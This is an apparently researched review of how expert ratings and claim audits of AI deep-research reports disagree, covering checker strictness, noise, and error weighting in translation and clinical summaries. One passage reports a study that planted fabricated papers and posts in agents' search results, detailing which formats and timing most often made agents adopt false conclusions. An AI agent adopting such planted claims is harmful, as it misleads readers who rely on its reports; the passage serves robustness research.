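In *DREAM*, Ben Avraham and colleagues exclude claims that their checker labels unverifiable from both the citation score and the factuality score. The factuality score starts from the 30 most important claims in a report. If the checker confirmed 12 of them, contradicted 3 and could not settle 15, the report would score 80%, even though the checker had confirmed only 40% of the claims. This rule most benefits reports full of obscure or vague claims.

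Even when a page opens, the checker may read only part of it. To save money, the *DEER* checker is given only the two passages of each page that look most relevant to the claim, each about 1,000 tokens long, and is instructed to be "extremely strict". On the 87 claims that people had marked as supported or not supported, it made 20 mistakes, an accuracy of 77%. Only five of the 87 were unsupported, so at least 15 of the mistakes were supported claims that it marked as unsupported. Its accuracy was higher, at 88%, on a test with many deliberately falsified claims. A checker like this is good at catching false claims, but it will make a sound report look worse than it is. Letting it read whole pages reduced its mistakes but cost nearly four times as much.

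### When the source itself is wrong

A claim can be false even when a checker is right that its source supports it. Ben Avraham and colleagues showed this with 15 pairs of claims. Each pair had a true claim and a plausible false version, each with a citation that supported it. They began with the true claims and replaced a growing share of them with the false versions until every claim was false.

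They scored each mixture with FACT, the citation score from a widely used test called DeepResearch Bench. The FACT score was the same for every mixture, from entirely true claims to entirely false ones. Their own factuality score fell steadily as the share of false claims grew. To produce that score, a checker searches the web for evidence for and against each claim. It words its searches neutrally, using "current inflation rate" instead of "inflation dropped to 2%", so that it doesn't find only pages that agree with the claim.

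FACT's score could not have changed, because every false claim came with a citation that supported it. The test shows that a claim can be fully supported by its citation and still be false, but it doesn't show how often this happens in real reports.

Results for three open-source agents are more realistic, though the sample is very small. The citation score below combines the share of checkable claims that have a citation with the share of cited claims that their sources support. Both scores are out of 100.

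| Agent | Citation score | Factuality score |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain Open Deep Research | 15.9 | 44.6 |
| Smolagents Open Deep Research | 4.8 | 58.2 |
| Tongyi Deep Research | 1.0 | 55.1 |

The agent with the best citation score was the least accurate. The agents run on different language models, and two of the agents have low citation scores mainly because they rarely cite anything, so this result doesn't mean that citing sources makes an agent less accurate.

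False sources can also mislead an agent on the main point of a report. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (July 2026), Zhu, Li and colleagues devised a false conclusion for each of 100 research questions and had a language model write documents arguing for it. The documents looked like papers, news articles, blogs or social media posts and were attributed to invented institutions. The researchers inserted them into the search results of two open-source agents, without publishing them, and ran each agent on three language models.

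No report reached the false conclusion without a planted document, but 54.7% did with one, not counting reports that only mentioned or disputed the conclusion. Adding more documents raised the rate only slightly, to a peak of 61.0% with three. Documents in the style of a research paper were the most persuasive (61.0%) and social media posts the least (37.5%). Timing mattered even more, since 85.5% of reports adopted the conclusion when the document arrived just before the agent began to write. Google's Gemini agent was also vulnerable, reaching the false conclusion in 27% of reports with one document and 54% with three.

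Zhu and colleagues didn't calculate citation scores for these reports, but a report that accurately cited a planted paper for its false conclusion would pass a citation audit on its most important claim. The percentages don't show how often this happens on the ordinary web, because the researchers made sure the agents would come across the planted documents.

Checking for truth instead of support helps only if the checker has better evidence than the agent did. Zhu and colleagues had a second agent check and correct finished reports claim by claim, using the same search results, including the planted misleading documents. For one of the two research agents, this cut the share of reports with the false conclusion from 60–76%, depending on the language model, to 20–58%. The researchers suspect that the second agent sometimes found the misleading documents again and believed them. They had used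 only documents that each of five language models recognised as misleading when it examined them one at a time, but those models were searching a web that did not contain the planted documents.

### Experts checking alone and with an AI checker

In March 2026, *DeepFact* reported how well specialists judge whether each claim in an AI report passes. Huang and colleagues recruited PhD students who had published as first authors in fields such as public health, education and control theory. In a pilot, more senior academics had paid less attention to fine detail. Each student wrote six questions in their specialty, received six AI reports in reply and picked the three they felt most confident checking.

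The researchers hid 143 claims with known correct verdicts among those the students checked. They made 120 of these by inserting an error into a real sentence from the reports. One error swapped the findings of two cited studies. Another changed "about one" resistance gene per 1,000 soil bacteria to one per 300. A third changed persistence from one of several factors in language learners' listening scores to "the primary factor". The other 23 were narrow claims that their sources clearly supported. The students knew that the batch included hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

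Unaided specialists gave the right verdict on 87 of the 143 hidden claims (60.8%), although they reported high confidence. They would have scored 84% by failing every claim, because 120 of the claims were planted errors. At most 23 of their 56 mistakes could have been on sound claims, so they passed at least 33 of the planted errors. Passing that many false claims makes a report look better than it is.

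The 60.8% is a poor estimate of specialists' accuracy on an ordinary report, because most of the hidden claims were false. Only 27% of the other claims in the test set turned out to be unsupported after all the corrections described below, even though the sampling had favoured risky claims. Specialists who accept most claims would therefore get more verdicts right on an ordinary report, but would still miss many of its errors.

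The students had difficulty finding the errors but could recognise them once somebody pointed them out. About a month after the study, the researchers showed them the hidden claims and explained how they had made them, and the students agreed with the intended verdict in 99.3% of cases.

Huang and colleagues concluded that no expert's first verdict should be final. In their procedure, called audit-then-score, an expert first gives a verdict on each claim, with reasons. An AI checker then examines every claim and must submit its own verdict, with evidence, wherever that differs from the current one. The expert, who doesn't know how good the checker is, compares the two arguments and keeps or changes the current verdict. The researchers score the checker against the verdicts only after these revisions. They can then repeat the process with a stronger checker, starting from the revised verdicts.

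| Round | AI checker that challenged the labels | Experts' accuracy on the hidden claims |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 60.8% |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 85.3% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% |

The counts below, calculated from the published percentages for the first challenge, show where the gain came from. The AI checker was right on 104 of the 143 claims (73%), so the experts and the checker did better together than either did alone. The experts accepted 32 correct challenges and 4 mistaken ones, and rejected 19 mistaken challenges and 8 correct ones. The experts and the checker agreed from the start on the remaining claims, but both were wrong on 16 of them. Those 16 verdicts didn't change because the procedure reopens a verdict only when someone disagrees with it.

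Some of the improvement may come from the experts taking a second look. No group of experts rechecked the disputed claims without the AI checker's evidence, so the study can't separate the two effects. Repeating the procedure was at least fairly quick. The full set of 944 claims took more than 400 hours of human work, but the three later rounds together took only about a third of the experts' time on the test claims.

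These results affect how to read other audits that treat human verdicts as the truth. In the ScholarQA-CS2 study, researchers and a language model agreed on 69% of citation checks, or 75% without the confusing claims, but those figures don't show which side was right when they disagreed. The human verdict isn't always more likely to be right. Huang and colleagues asked experts to re-examine 30 of the ExpertQA verdicts that their agent had disputed. The experts, who could use search engines and AI tools but didn't see either side's answer, sided with the agent on 28.

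### Automatic checkers that are too strict or too lenient

Few teams can pay for hundreds of hours of expert time, so most large audits use language models. Huang and colleagues compared several automatic checkers on the 621 claims in their test set, about 60% of which were supported according to the final labels. The last column below shows roughly what share of the claims each checker would have passed, calculated from its published precision and recall.

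| Checker | Correct verdicts | Supported claims that it passed | All claims that it passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 37.0% | 31% |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 40.6% | 32% |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 83.4% | 88.2% | 62% |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 98.9% | 89% |

The same claims could score 31% or 89%, depending on the tool. VeriScore and SAFE split sentences into small facts and look for each one in short extracts from search results. The evidence for a claim in a research report is often spread over a whole paper, and when these tools don't find it they tend to mark the claim unsupported. GPT-Researcher reads more widely but accepts pages as evidence merely for being on the right topic.

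DeepFact-Eval comes closest to the true share, but it had an advantage because the experts settled the final labels partly by judging challenges it raised in the last two rounds. The labels may therefore lean towards its way of assessing evidence. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this risk and plan further expert checks to correct for it.

Much of the apparent conflict between ratings and audits could come from the choice of checker. If a strict checker fails half the claims in a report that experts admired, the experts may still have missed very little. Some of the failures may involve pages that wouldn't open, citations traced to the wrong sentence, or evidence further down the page than the checker read, and we would want to count these before blaming the experts. If experts disliked a report that passed its audit, the checker may have been lenient, or the audit may have ignored claims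 without a source. The cited sources may also have been wrong, in which case the experts could have been right to mark the report down.

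## How much of the disagreement is real and how much is noise

Experts miss false claims and checkers reject sound ones. Some of these mistakes are random, meaning that a different expert or a second run of the same checker would give another answer. Random mistakes make two scores disagree even when both measure the same thing, so a weak correlation between ratings and audits doesn't by itself show that they measure different things.

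### What noise does to a correlation

The size of the effect depends on how reliable each score is. Reliability is the share of a score's variation that reflects real differences between reports, with the rest being noise. Researchers can estimate it by scoring the same reports twice, independently, and correlating the results. The psychologist Charles Spearman published the formula in 1904, and the effect is known as attenuation:

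observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one score × reliability of the other)

Suppose the true correlation between experts' ratings and audit scores is 0.6, the ratings have a reliability of 0.5, and the audit has a reliability of 0.7. The observed correlation would then be 0.6 × √(0.5 × 0.7), or about 0.35. Someone who saw only the 0.35 might conclude that ratings and audits have little in common.

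The formula assumes that the errors in the two scores are unrelated. If clear writing makes both the expert and the checker too generous, the observed correlation will be higher than the formula predicts. The formula also covers only random errors, so a checker that makes the same mistake every time will look perfectly reliable. For example, in *LIFESEARCH*, a test of research agents on everyday and professional questions, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) had several language models judge 402 pass-or-fail criteria three times each, all of which experts had already judged. One model, Gemini 3.5 Flash with its reasoning turned off, gave the same verdict all three times on 99.0% of the criteria but agreed with the experts on only 75.6%.

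### Averaging over many reports

Random errors largely cancel out in an average. If a single rating is typically off by 10 points, the average of 100 ratings is typically off by about 1, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of ratings.

A system's average over many reports is much more reliable than its score on a single report. Suppose the true averages of several systems have a standard deviation of 4 points, and a report's rating differs from its system's average by about 10 points because of the question, the rater and luck. With one report per system, the reliability of the comparison is 16 / (16 + 100), or 0.14. With 100 reports per system, it is 16 / (16 + 1), or 0.94. If the audit is equally reliable, a true correlation of 0.6 between system averages would appear as 0.08 with one report per system and 0.56 with 100.

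Averaging helps less when the systems are nearly equal. If their true averages have a standard deviation of only 1 point, 100 reports per system give a reliability of 0.5, and the same true correlation would appear as 0.30. Wang and colleagues had each agent answer 203 questions three times. Even so, Tencent's Hy4 Preview (49.7%) and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 (49.2%) finished so close that another set of runs could easily reverse their order, since each agent's score typically varied by about a point from run to run.

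More reports don't make up for having few systems to compare. Six systems form 15 pairs, so swapping two neighbours in one ranking changes Kendall's tau by 0.13. Even if one ranking were random, tau would be at least 0.47 about one time in seven.

### The ScholarQA-CS2 correlations

In the ScholarQA-CS2 study, experts ranked reports from six systems, and Hwang and colleagues compared the experts' preferences with an automatic score at both levels. They repeated the comparison using only the pairs of reports on which the two experts agreed.

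| Kendall's tau between preference and automatic score | All pairs | Pairs on which the experts agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Single reports | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Systems | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Systems, without Elicit | 0.70 | 1.00 |

Only half of the automatic score comes from citations, so these figures don't compare preference with an audit alone. The study reports no system-level figure for the citation measures by themselves.

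The higher figures in the right-hand column suggest that noise in the experts' choices lowers the correlation. But part of the rise occurs because experts agree most often when one report is plainly better, and those pairs are also easier to rank with an automatic score.

We can roughly correct for noise at the level of single reports. If both scores are approximately normally distributed, a tau of 0.25 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.38. When Hwang and colleagues repeated the scoring with several language models, the models' overall scores correlated with each other at 0.73 to 0.92, so 0.8 is a plausible reliability for the automatic score. The experts' reliability is harder to estimate. If it was 0.5, the true correlation would be about 0.6, and if it was 0.3, nearly 0.8. Noise could therefore account for much of the apparent disagreement, but in either case some of it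 would be real.

Even the experts' level of agreement depends on how ties count. Hwang and colleagues say that agreement rises from 55.0% to 82.9% if pairs where one expert chose a tie and the other chose a winner get half credit, but half credit could raise it to 77.5% at most. If 82.9% reflects full credit, the two experts preferred opposite reports in only about one pair in six.

Averaging over about 100 reports per system should remove most of the random error from the system-level scores. Yet tau between the expert and automatic rankings was only 0.40, mainly because the experts consistently placed Elicit lower than the automatic score did. Averaging doesn't remove a consistent difference, so this disagreement isn't random noise, whatever its cause.

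The 0.70 is probably too optimistic, because removing the worst-fitting system after seeing the results nearly always improves agreement among the rest. The published rankings give slightly different values from these, 0.47 with Elicit and 0.80 without it, but these differences are trivial for so few systems.

Hwang and colleagues also show how much the choice of systems matters. The table gives the share of pairs on which the two experts agreed and the share on which the automatic score agreed with an expert.

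| Systems compared | Expert and expert | Automatic score and expert |
|---|---|---|
| The two that experts ranked highest | 55.3% | 43.4% |
| The three that experts ranked highest | 57.0% | 44.6% |
| All six | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| One high, one middling, one low | 64.1% | 71.4% |
| The highest and the lowest | 73.1% | 83.7% |

The same experts and the same automatic score agree on 43% or 84% of pairs, depending on which systems are included. High agreement in a study of systems that differ widely in quality is weak evidence that the score can separate two good ones.

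### Systems that lead on quality but not on accuracy

The ScholarQA-CS2 score combines several criteria, so it can't show whether systems rank differently on quality than on accuracy. Two other studies scored quality and accuracy separately.

*Nomad* (Jia, Kamboj and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that is given a broad goal, such as finding overlooked trends in global health, and chooses its own questions. The technology group G42 and its subsidiary Inception built the agent and evaluated it with a language model as grader. They compared it with OpenAI's o3-deep-research and the open-source GPT Researcher on two topics, with and without a supplied set of documents, using 35 reports per system each time. Their "factuality" score, like the one Fan and colleagues use, measures support. Each cell below gives quality first and support second, both out of 100.

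| Topic and material | GPT Researcher | o3-deep-research | Nomad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global health, with documents | 58.6 / 27.6 | 54.2 / 74.5 | 60.1 / 50.9 |
| AI agents, with documents | 57.0 / 36.1 | 59.3 / 82.4 | 63.1 / 45.5 |
| Global health, web only | 57.0 / 47.8 | 53.8 / 72.9 | 61.6 / 59.5 |
| AI agents, web only | 54.7 / 40.0 | 57.9 / 79.4 | 59.8 / 68.2 |

Nomad led on quality and o3-deep-research led on support in all four comparisons. The gaps in support are large, but Nomad's lead on quality depends on which criteria are counted. The quality score is an unweighted average of marks for analysis, coverage, presentation, originality and actionability (how far a reader could act on the report), and Nomad's lead came from the last two. Averaging only the first three puts o3-deep-research first, Nomad second and GPT Researcher third in every comparison, the same order as on support.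 Originality and actionability are real merits, but Nomad was designed to provide them, and its developers chose the criteria.

Two audits of the same reports could also disagree. On AI agents with documents, one audit scored Nomad 37 points below o3-deep-research on support. The other, a program that looked for each number in the cited sources, scored Nomad slightly higher, at 65.9 against 64.7.

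Another experiment gives better evidence that quality and support can vary independently, because it changed only one part of Nomad. Before Nomad writes a report, a second model, the verifier, checks its findings. Jia and colleagues tried three models as the verifier. In reports on global health that used only web search, support ranged from 39.7 to 67.8, while quality stayed between 60.9 and 63.5. The version with the worst support had the highest quality score, and the same was true for reports on AI agents. With supplied documents, the choice of verifier affected support less. The quality grader judged the text of the reports, so it was unlikely to detect that their sources had become less adequate.

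Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026) cover more systems in *MiroEval*. They work for or with MiroMind, which makes three of the 13 agents they tested, including the one that came first overall. One OpenAI model scored quality and another searched the web to check each claim, so this study measures factual accuracy instead of support. On the 70 questions without attachments, tau between quality and accuracy was 0.31. Excluding MiroMind's agents, which all did well on both, lowers it to 0.02.

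The table shows six of the agents. The claim counts are averages per question, calculated from the published totals. "Unsettled" claims are those the checker could neither confirm nor refute.

| Agent | Quality | Accuracy | Right claims | Wrong claims | Unsettled claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiroThinker-H1 | 76.7 | 81.1 | 54 | 2 | 10 |
| Kimi | 75.7 | 65.4 | 53 | 9 | 18 |
| OpenAI | 73.8 | 83.3 | 48 | 2 | 7 |
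| ChatGLM | 63.2 | 68.6 | 59 | 8 | 14 |
| Grok | 58.7 | 63.7 | 27 | 5 | 10 |
| Manus | 55.4 | 72.6 | 28 | 3 | 7 |

Kimi and OpenAI had similar quality scores, but their accuracy differed by 18 points. The average Kimi report had about five more right claims than the average OpenAI report, six more wrong ones and 11 more unsettled ones. ChatGLM made more right claims than any other agent but came tenth for accuracy. Among the 13 agents, those that made more claims tended to get a smaller share right, but Grok made few claims and was the least accurate, while MiroThinker-H1 made many and got few wrong.

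Some of the accuracy ranking is noise. When Ye and colleagues rechecked four agents' reports on 30 questions with attachments, one agent's accuracy varied by 3.7 points between runs. On the questions without attachments, six of the 13 agents are within 4.5 points of each other, so their order means little. The gap between Kimi and OpenAI is far too large to be noise.

Agreement also varied with the type of question. For the ten agents that answered both sets, tau between quality and accuracy was 0.42 on questions without attachments and 0.82 on questions with them. However, six agents had accuracy scores within 1.7 points of each other on the questions with attachments, so some of the close agreement there may be luck.

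### Studies that found agreement

*Mind2Report* gives almost the opposite picture. It compares 12 systems on commercial questions. Ranking them by relevance (how well the report matches key points listed by experts) gives nearly the same order as ranking them by the share of claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro judged to lack support, with a tau of 0.94. Researchers at the University of Science and Technology of China and the company iFLYTEK built the agent that came first on both measures, but removing it hardly changes the agreement.

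A likely reason is that the systems differ greatly in ability, and a much stronger system tends to be better at everything. Their share of unsupported claims runs from 6% to 25% and their relevance score from 45 to 75. Jia and colleagues' results are consistent with this: replacing Nomad's main research model with the newer GPT-5 raised both quality and support in all four comparisons. The agents in *MiroEval* are mostly commercial products of more similar strength, so choices such as how many claims to make affect their ranking more.

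Even in *Mind2Report*, the scores may not move together when the change to the agent is narrower. The agent left similar shares of claims unsupported without its planning step (12.8%) and without its evidence-filtering step (13.6%), but its reports scored 60.5 for structure in the first case and 80.4 in the second.

*Mind2Report* also has some of the strongest evidence that people rate reports higher when their claims are better supported. Financial analysts rated 50 reports, and their overall ratings had a correlation of −0.69 with the share of unsupported claims, about as strong as the 0.65 correlation with relevance. The share of unsupported claims had a weaker correlation with their quality ratings, at −0.41. These are Spearman correlations, which are usually larger in magnitude than Kendall's tau on the same data. The analysts also rated reliability separately, which may have made them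 pay more attention to it.

*LIFESEARCH*, from Tencent, leaves open whether quality and accuracy agree, because both rankings it compares mix the two. For each question, experts wrote about 20 criteria covering completeness and accuracy, and Gemini 3.1 Pro decided which ones a report met. On 30 questions, the ranking of seven systems by these criteria had a tau of 0.81 with a human ranking. The human annotators were told to rank reports by accuracy, completeness and formatting. The agreement shows that the score can stand in for that kind of human ranking.

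The only disagreements involved Tencent's own Hy3, which the automatic score placed fifth and the annotators last. On the full set of 203 questions, two neighbouring pairs of systems swap places, so tau with the human ranking would still be 0.81, but the disagreements would involve different pairs.

### Agreement between systems, disagreement within them

Two scores can rank systems in the same order but rank the reports from each system in opposite orders. In this invented example, three systems each wrote three reports. Each cell gives an expert's rating of the report out of 10 and the share of its claims that are accurate.

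| System | Report 1 | Report 2 | Report 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 / 80% | 7 / 85% | 6 / 90% | 7 / 85% |
| B | 6 / 70% | 5 / 75% | 4 / 80% | 5 / 75% |
| C | 4 / 60% | 3 / 65% | 2 / 70% | 3 / 65% |

The systems' average scores rank them in the same order on both measures, so tau between systems is 1. Within each system, the better-rated report is always less accurate, so tau is −1. Pooling all nine reports gives an ordinary correlation of 0.6, which hides the reversal within systems.

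Real systems could produce a milder version of this pattern. A stronger model raises both scores, so the scores agree when systems are compared. Within one system, a more ambitious report may impress the expert but also contain more claims that can go wrong. Noise also has a greater effect within a system, because its reports usually differ less from each other than from other systems' reports, which makes both scores less reliable.

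None of these studies gives the correlation within a single system. Hwang and colleagues' figure of 0.25 for single reports comes from comparing different systems' answers to the same question. The analysts' 50 reports in *Mind2Report* may have come from systems of very different ability, which would make the correlation stronger than it is within any one of them. Jia and colleagues scored 35 reports from each system on both quality and support, so they could calculate the correlation within each system, but they published only the averages. Those averages can help someone choose which agent to subscribe to, but a reader who already has a report from that agent needs the within-system correlation to know whether the report's high rating makes its claims more likely to be right.

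## How much each wrong claim should count

A plain error rate gives a misdated reference the same weight as a false conclusion. Suppose an audit finds errors in 10 of a report's 100 claims, but an expert rates the report highly. We can't tell from the error rate whether the expert missed the errors or forgave them, because it doesn't show what the errors were.

### Severity, centrality and detectability

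Severity is how wrong a claim is. Centrality is how much the report's conclusion, or a decision based on it, depends on the claim. Detectability is how likely the reader is to notice the error. An error can be high on one of these and low on another, as in these invented examples from a report on whether a hospital should adopt a stroke-prevention drug.

| Error | Severity | Centrality | Detectability |
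|---|---|---|---|
| Dates a 2019 trial to 2018 | Low | Low | High for anyone who looks up the trial |
| Places the manufacturer in Norway instead of Japan | High | Low | High for anyone who knows the company |
| Says the drug prevents 12 strokes per 1,000 patients, when the trial found 10 and the hospital requires 11 | Low | High | Low without opening the trial |
| Gives ten times the correct dose | High | High | High for a doctor, low for a manager |

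When the errors are mild or peripheral, a high rating and a poor audit score can both be fair. But if a central error was hard to detect, an expert who rated the report highly probably missed it, so the rating shouldn't reassure anyone. If a central error was easy to detect, the expert either read carelessly or cared more about the report's other qualities, and researchers would have to ask which.

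How easy an error is to spot also depends on the reader. A doctor would recognise the tenfold dose as a slip, mentally correct it and perhaps lower the rating only a little. A manager might copy the number into a purchasing plan. An expert can therefore forgive an error that would harm the person who asked for the report.

Weighting claims differently can change an audit's score even if every verdict stays the same. In the Kosmos audit, 79% of the 102 statements were accurate, but only 11 of the 19 interpretations among them were. Conclusions are usually interpretations, so an auditor might count each interpretation five times, which would lower the score to 70%. Five is arbitrary here, although translation researchers use the same ratio for serious errors.

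### Weighted errors in machine translation

People who evaluate machine translation have argued about overall scores and error counts for much longer than those who evaluate research agents. The best-known comparison, *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021), used Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework in which annotators highlight each error in a translation and label its type and severity. Fixed weights then turn the labels into a penalty for each segment of text.

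| Error | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Segment too garbled for annotators to pick out single errors | 25 |
| Any other major error | 5 |
| Minor error | 1 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Matter of taste | 0 |

The team tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it best balanced stable rankings with the ability to tell systems apart. That reason is statistical and doesn't show that readers find a major error five times as bad as a minor one.

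Professional translators annotated translations of two sets of news articles, one from English to German and one from Chinese to English. There were ten translations of each set, some by people and the rest by machines. All but one already had overall scores from the 2020 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which compares systems every year. Crowd workers had scored the translations from Chinese, and a mix of researchers and translators had scored those into German. A separate group of professionals also gave each segment an overall score from 0 to 6, without marking errors. The table shows how some of the rankings changed.

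| Translation | WMT overall scores | Professionals' overall scores | Professionals' weighted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Into German: human paraphrase | 10th | 3rd | 3rd |
| Into German: OPPO's system | 2nd | 5th | 5th |
| From Chinese: human translation B | 9th (last) | 2nd | 2nd |
| From Chinese: VolcTrans | 1st | 3rd | 3rd |
| From Chinese: DiDi's system | 2nd | 9th | 9th |

Ranking the translations by weighted errors put every human translation above every machine translation, which the WMT scores had not done. For one of the human translations, linguists had reworded an existing German translation as freely as they could. Freitag and colleagues think less expert raters marked this paraphrase down because it wasn't literal.

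In the middle column, professionals who gave only overall scores produced almost the same order as those who marked errors, with one adjacent pair swapped in German and one tie in Chinese. This complicates the case for marking errors, because most of the reordering seems to come from who the raters were. The WMT raters who scored the Chinese translations were also at a disadvantage because they compared each translation with a human reference instead of the original text.

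A rough calculation from the published scores suggests that the human translations would still have come first if major errors had counted the same as minor ones, rather than five times as much. The weighting mainly widened the gap. On single segments, though, the two groups of professionals agreed only moderately, with a Kendall's tau of about 0.5. Either method could therefore have been used to choose a translation system, but the two might have given different results for a single passage.

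### Marking errors before giving a score

*Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) proposed a procedure that uses both kinds of judgment. The rater highlights every error in a segment and labels it minor or major, then gives the segment an overall score from 0 to 100 with the highlighted errors still in view. The rater doesn't have to classify errors by type, and the score isn't calculated by a formula.

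Letting the rater choose the score avoids some faults of the penalty formula. Under the formula, a long passage collects more penalties than a short one of the same quality, and one mistake can count twice. In one German example, one wrong choice of verb made two separate words wrong, and the annotator marked both.

The team tested the procedure on 13 English-to-German translations. Its overall scores put 74 of the 78 possible pairs in the same order as an earlier, high-quality MQM annotation. Agreement was lower when the team instead applied the MQM formula to the errors the same raters had marked. The new procedure was also faster, at about 34 seconds per segment compared with 49 for MQM.

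In one quality check, the researchers replaced part of some translations with random words. Raters marked the damaged passage 56% of the time, but they gave the damaged version a lower overall score 86% of the time. Raters can evidently react to an error without marking it, so an unmarked error isn't always one they missed. However, random words are far easier to notice than a wrong figure in a research report.

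Error Span Annotation is now normal practice. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that the 2025 conference used it for all but two of the language pairs evaluated by people, and used MQM for those two.

*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version in which raters see several translations of the same document side by side. They still mark errors and score each translation, but the scale now has descriptions. A score of 45 to 60, for instance, means the text is usable only after substantial revision. In a trial on English-to-Japanese translation, showing three translations at once instead of one cut the time per segment from 78 to 54 seconds and the average gap between two raters' scores from 20 to 17 points. Raters also marked fewer errors per segment (1.5 instead of 1.9),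 so some of the time saved may have come from less thorough marking.

### Serious errors that quick raters don't mark

Thirty-four seconds is very little time to compare two texts. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) had professional translators annotate part of WMT's 2024 English-to-Russian data without time pressure. The translators spent a median of 6.3 minutes on each segment and marked 4.66 errors per segment, compared with 0.65 by the original WMT raters. They marked 90% of the errors that the WMT raters had found, while the WMT raters had marked only 21% of the errors that the translators found.

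The slower group marked about eight times as many major errors as the WMT raters, but only about six times as many minor ones. The two groups may have drawn the line between major and minor differently, but with a difference this large, it seems much more likely that the WMT raters missed errors than that they chose to ignore trivial ones. Time may not fully explain the difference, since the slower group was also better qualified.

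In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2026), Riley, Deutsch and colleagues found that reviewing an earlier set of MQM annotations improved them, mostly because reviewers marked errors that the first pass had missed.

Popov and colleagues also show that the choice of weights can change which translation ranks first. Their annotators graded errors from 1 (barely noticeable) to 5 (critical) and rated each segment's accuracy and fluency out of 100. The table compares a human translation with one by Claude 3.5. Lower penalties are better.

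| Measure, from the same annotators | Human | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Fluency | 87.1 | 78.8 |
| Average of accuracy and fluency | 83.9 | 80.6 |
| Penalty with MQM's weights | 9.38 | 9.27 |
| Penalty from adding up the severity grades | 12.15 | 12.56 |

Claude's translation comes out ahead under MQM's weights and the human's comes out ahead if we add up the grades, both by tiny margins. Two grade-3 errors add a larger penalty than one grade-4 error if we add up the grades (6 against 4), but a smaller one under MQM's weights (2 against 5). Since errors of meaning tended to be severe and errors of style mild, MQM's weights favour the more accurate translation. The overall ratings favour the human by a wider margin because they give fluency half the weight. Two people may therefore agree about every error in both translations and still disagree about which is better.

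### Harm ratings for hospital discharge summaries

When a patient leaves hospital, a doctor writes a summary of the stay for whoever takes over the patient's care. Williams, Raghu Subramanian and colleagues compared doctors' summaries with ones written by GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, for 100 stays at a San Francisco hospital (*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*, *JAMA Internal Medicine*, 2025).

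Two hospital doctors checked each pair of summaries against the patient's full notes without knowing who or what had written them. They rated the potential harm of each error, and of each summary as a whole, from 0 to 7, where 1 means distress or inconvenience and 4 means permanent harm. They also rated each summary's overall quality, as did two other doctors, from general practice or nursing facilities, who hadn't searched for errors.

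| Average per summary | Model | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality (1 to 5) | 3.67 | 3.77 |
| Omissions | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| Inaccuracies | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Invented content | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| All errors | 2.91 | 1.82 |
| Potential harm of each error (0 to 7) | 1.35 | 1.34 |
| Potential harm of the whole summary (0 to 7) | 0.84 | 0.36 |

The model made 60% more errors, but the difference in quality was small enough to be chance. The extra errors don't seem to have been trivial, because the average error was equally harmful in both sets. Weighting errors by severity therefore still leaves the model's total about 60% higher. Doctors also rated the model's summaries as more harmful overall, which Williams and colleagues suggest may reflect the cumulative effect of more errors.

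A better explanation is that nearly all the errors were mild and reviewers found the model's summaries more concise and more coherent. They also rated the summaries less comprehensive, so they had noticed that material was missing. Reviewers seem to have weighed errors against other qualities, at least in part. The evidence would be stronger if the doctors who searched for errors had given all the quality ratings.

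Omissions account for about four-fifths of the model's extra errors and for 10 of the 11 errors in the two sets that reviewers thought could cause permanent harm. A claim audit would have missed all of these omissions. The model made 1.16 errors per summary that were inaccuracies or invented content, and the physicians made 0.96. An ordinary audit would therefore have shown the two sets to be nearly equal, as the quality ratings did, and both would have understated the difference in potential harm.

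A larger Dutch study suggests that total scores can hide differences in how much clinicians trust a summary. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, clinicians scored 292 pairs of summaries for completeness, correctness and conciseness. The median total was 14 out of 15 for both the physicians' summaries and the model's. But when asked whether they trusted each summary, both reviewers said yes for 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and only 85.3% of the model's. Brevity could make up for missing details in the total score, but apparently not in a clinician's decision to rely on the summary.

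### Importance weights for claims in AI-written answers

Translation evaluation has focused mostly on the severity of errors, in a setting where segments are short and have no conclusion for other sentences to support. In a research report, a claim's centrality to the conclusion matters at least as much as severity, and several teams have tried to build centrality into claim audits.

In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) tested whether audits detect when an answer gets its main point wrong. They had a language model write paragraph-length answers to 6,733 questions. The model then made two altered versions of each answer, one without the most important fact and one with that fact falsified. In one example, the falsified version makes Geronimo a leader of the Sioux instead of the Apache and changes little else.

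FactScore, which gives every claim equal weight, barely changed. The team then had a model label each claim's importance to the question as vital, okay or less important, regardless of whether the claim was true, and calculated the score from the vital claims alone. The table shows the percentage of claims that were accurate.

| Questions | Claims counted | Original answer | Key fact removed | Key fact falsified |
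|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a single answer | All | 82.6 | 82.8 | 76.6 |
| With a single answer | Vital only | 72.8 | 72.2 | 48.7 |
| Open-ended | All | 83.6 | 83.6 | 78.8 |
| Open-ended | Vital only | 82.7 | 82.9 | 75.4 |

Counting only vital claims made the score four times as sensitive to a falsified key fact when the question had a single answer. It hardly helped for open-ended questions, which are the kind research agents usually get. The model labelled about 11 of the 29 claims in an open-ended answer as vital, so one false claim still had little effect on the average. Removing the key fact made no difference in any row, just as omissions went undetected in the discharge summaries.

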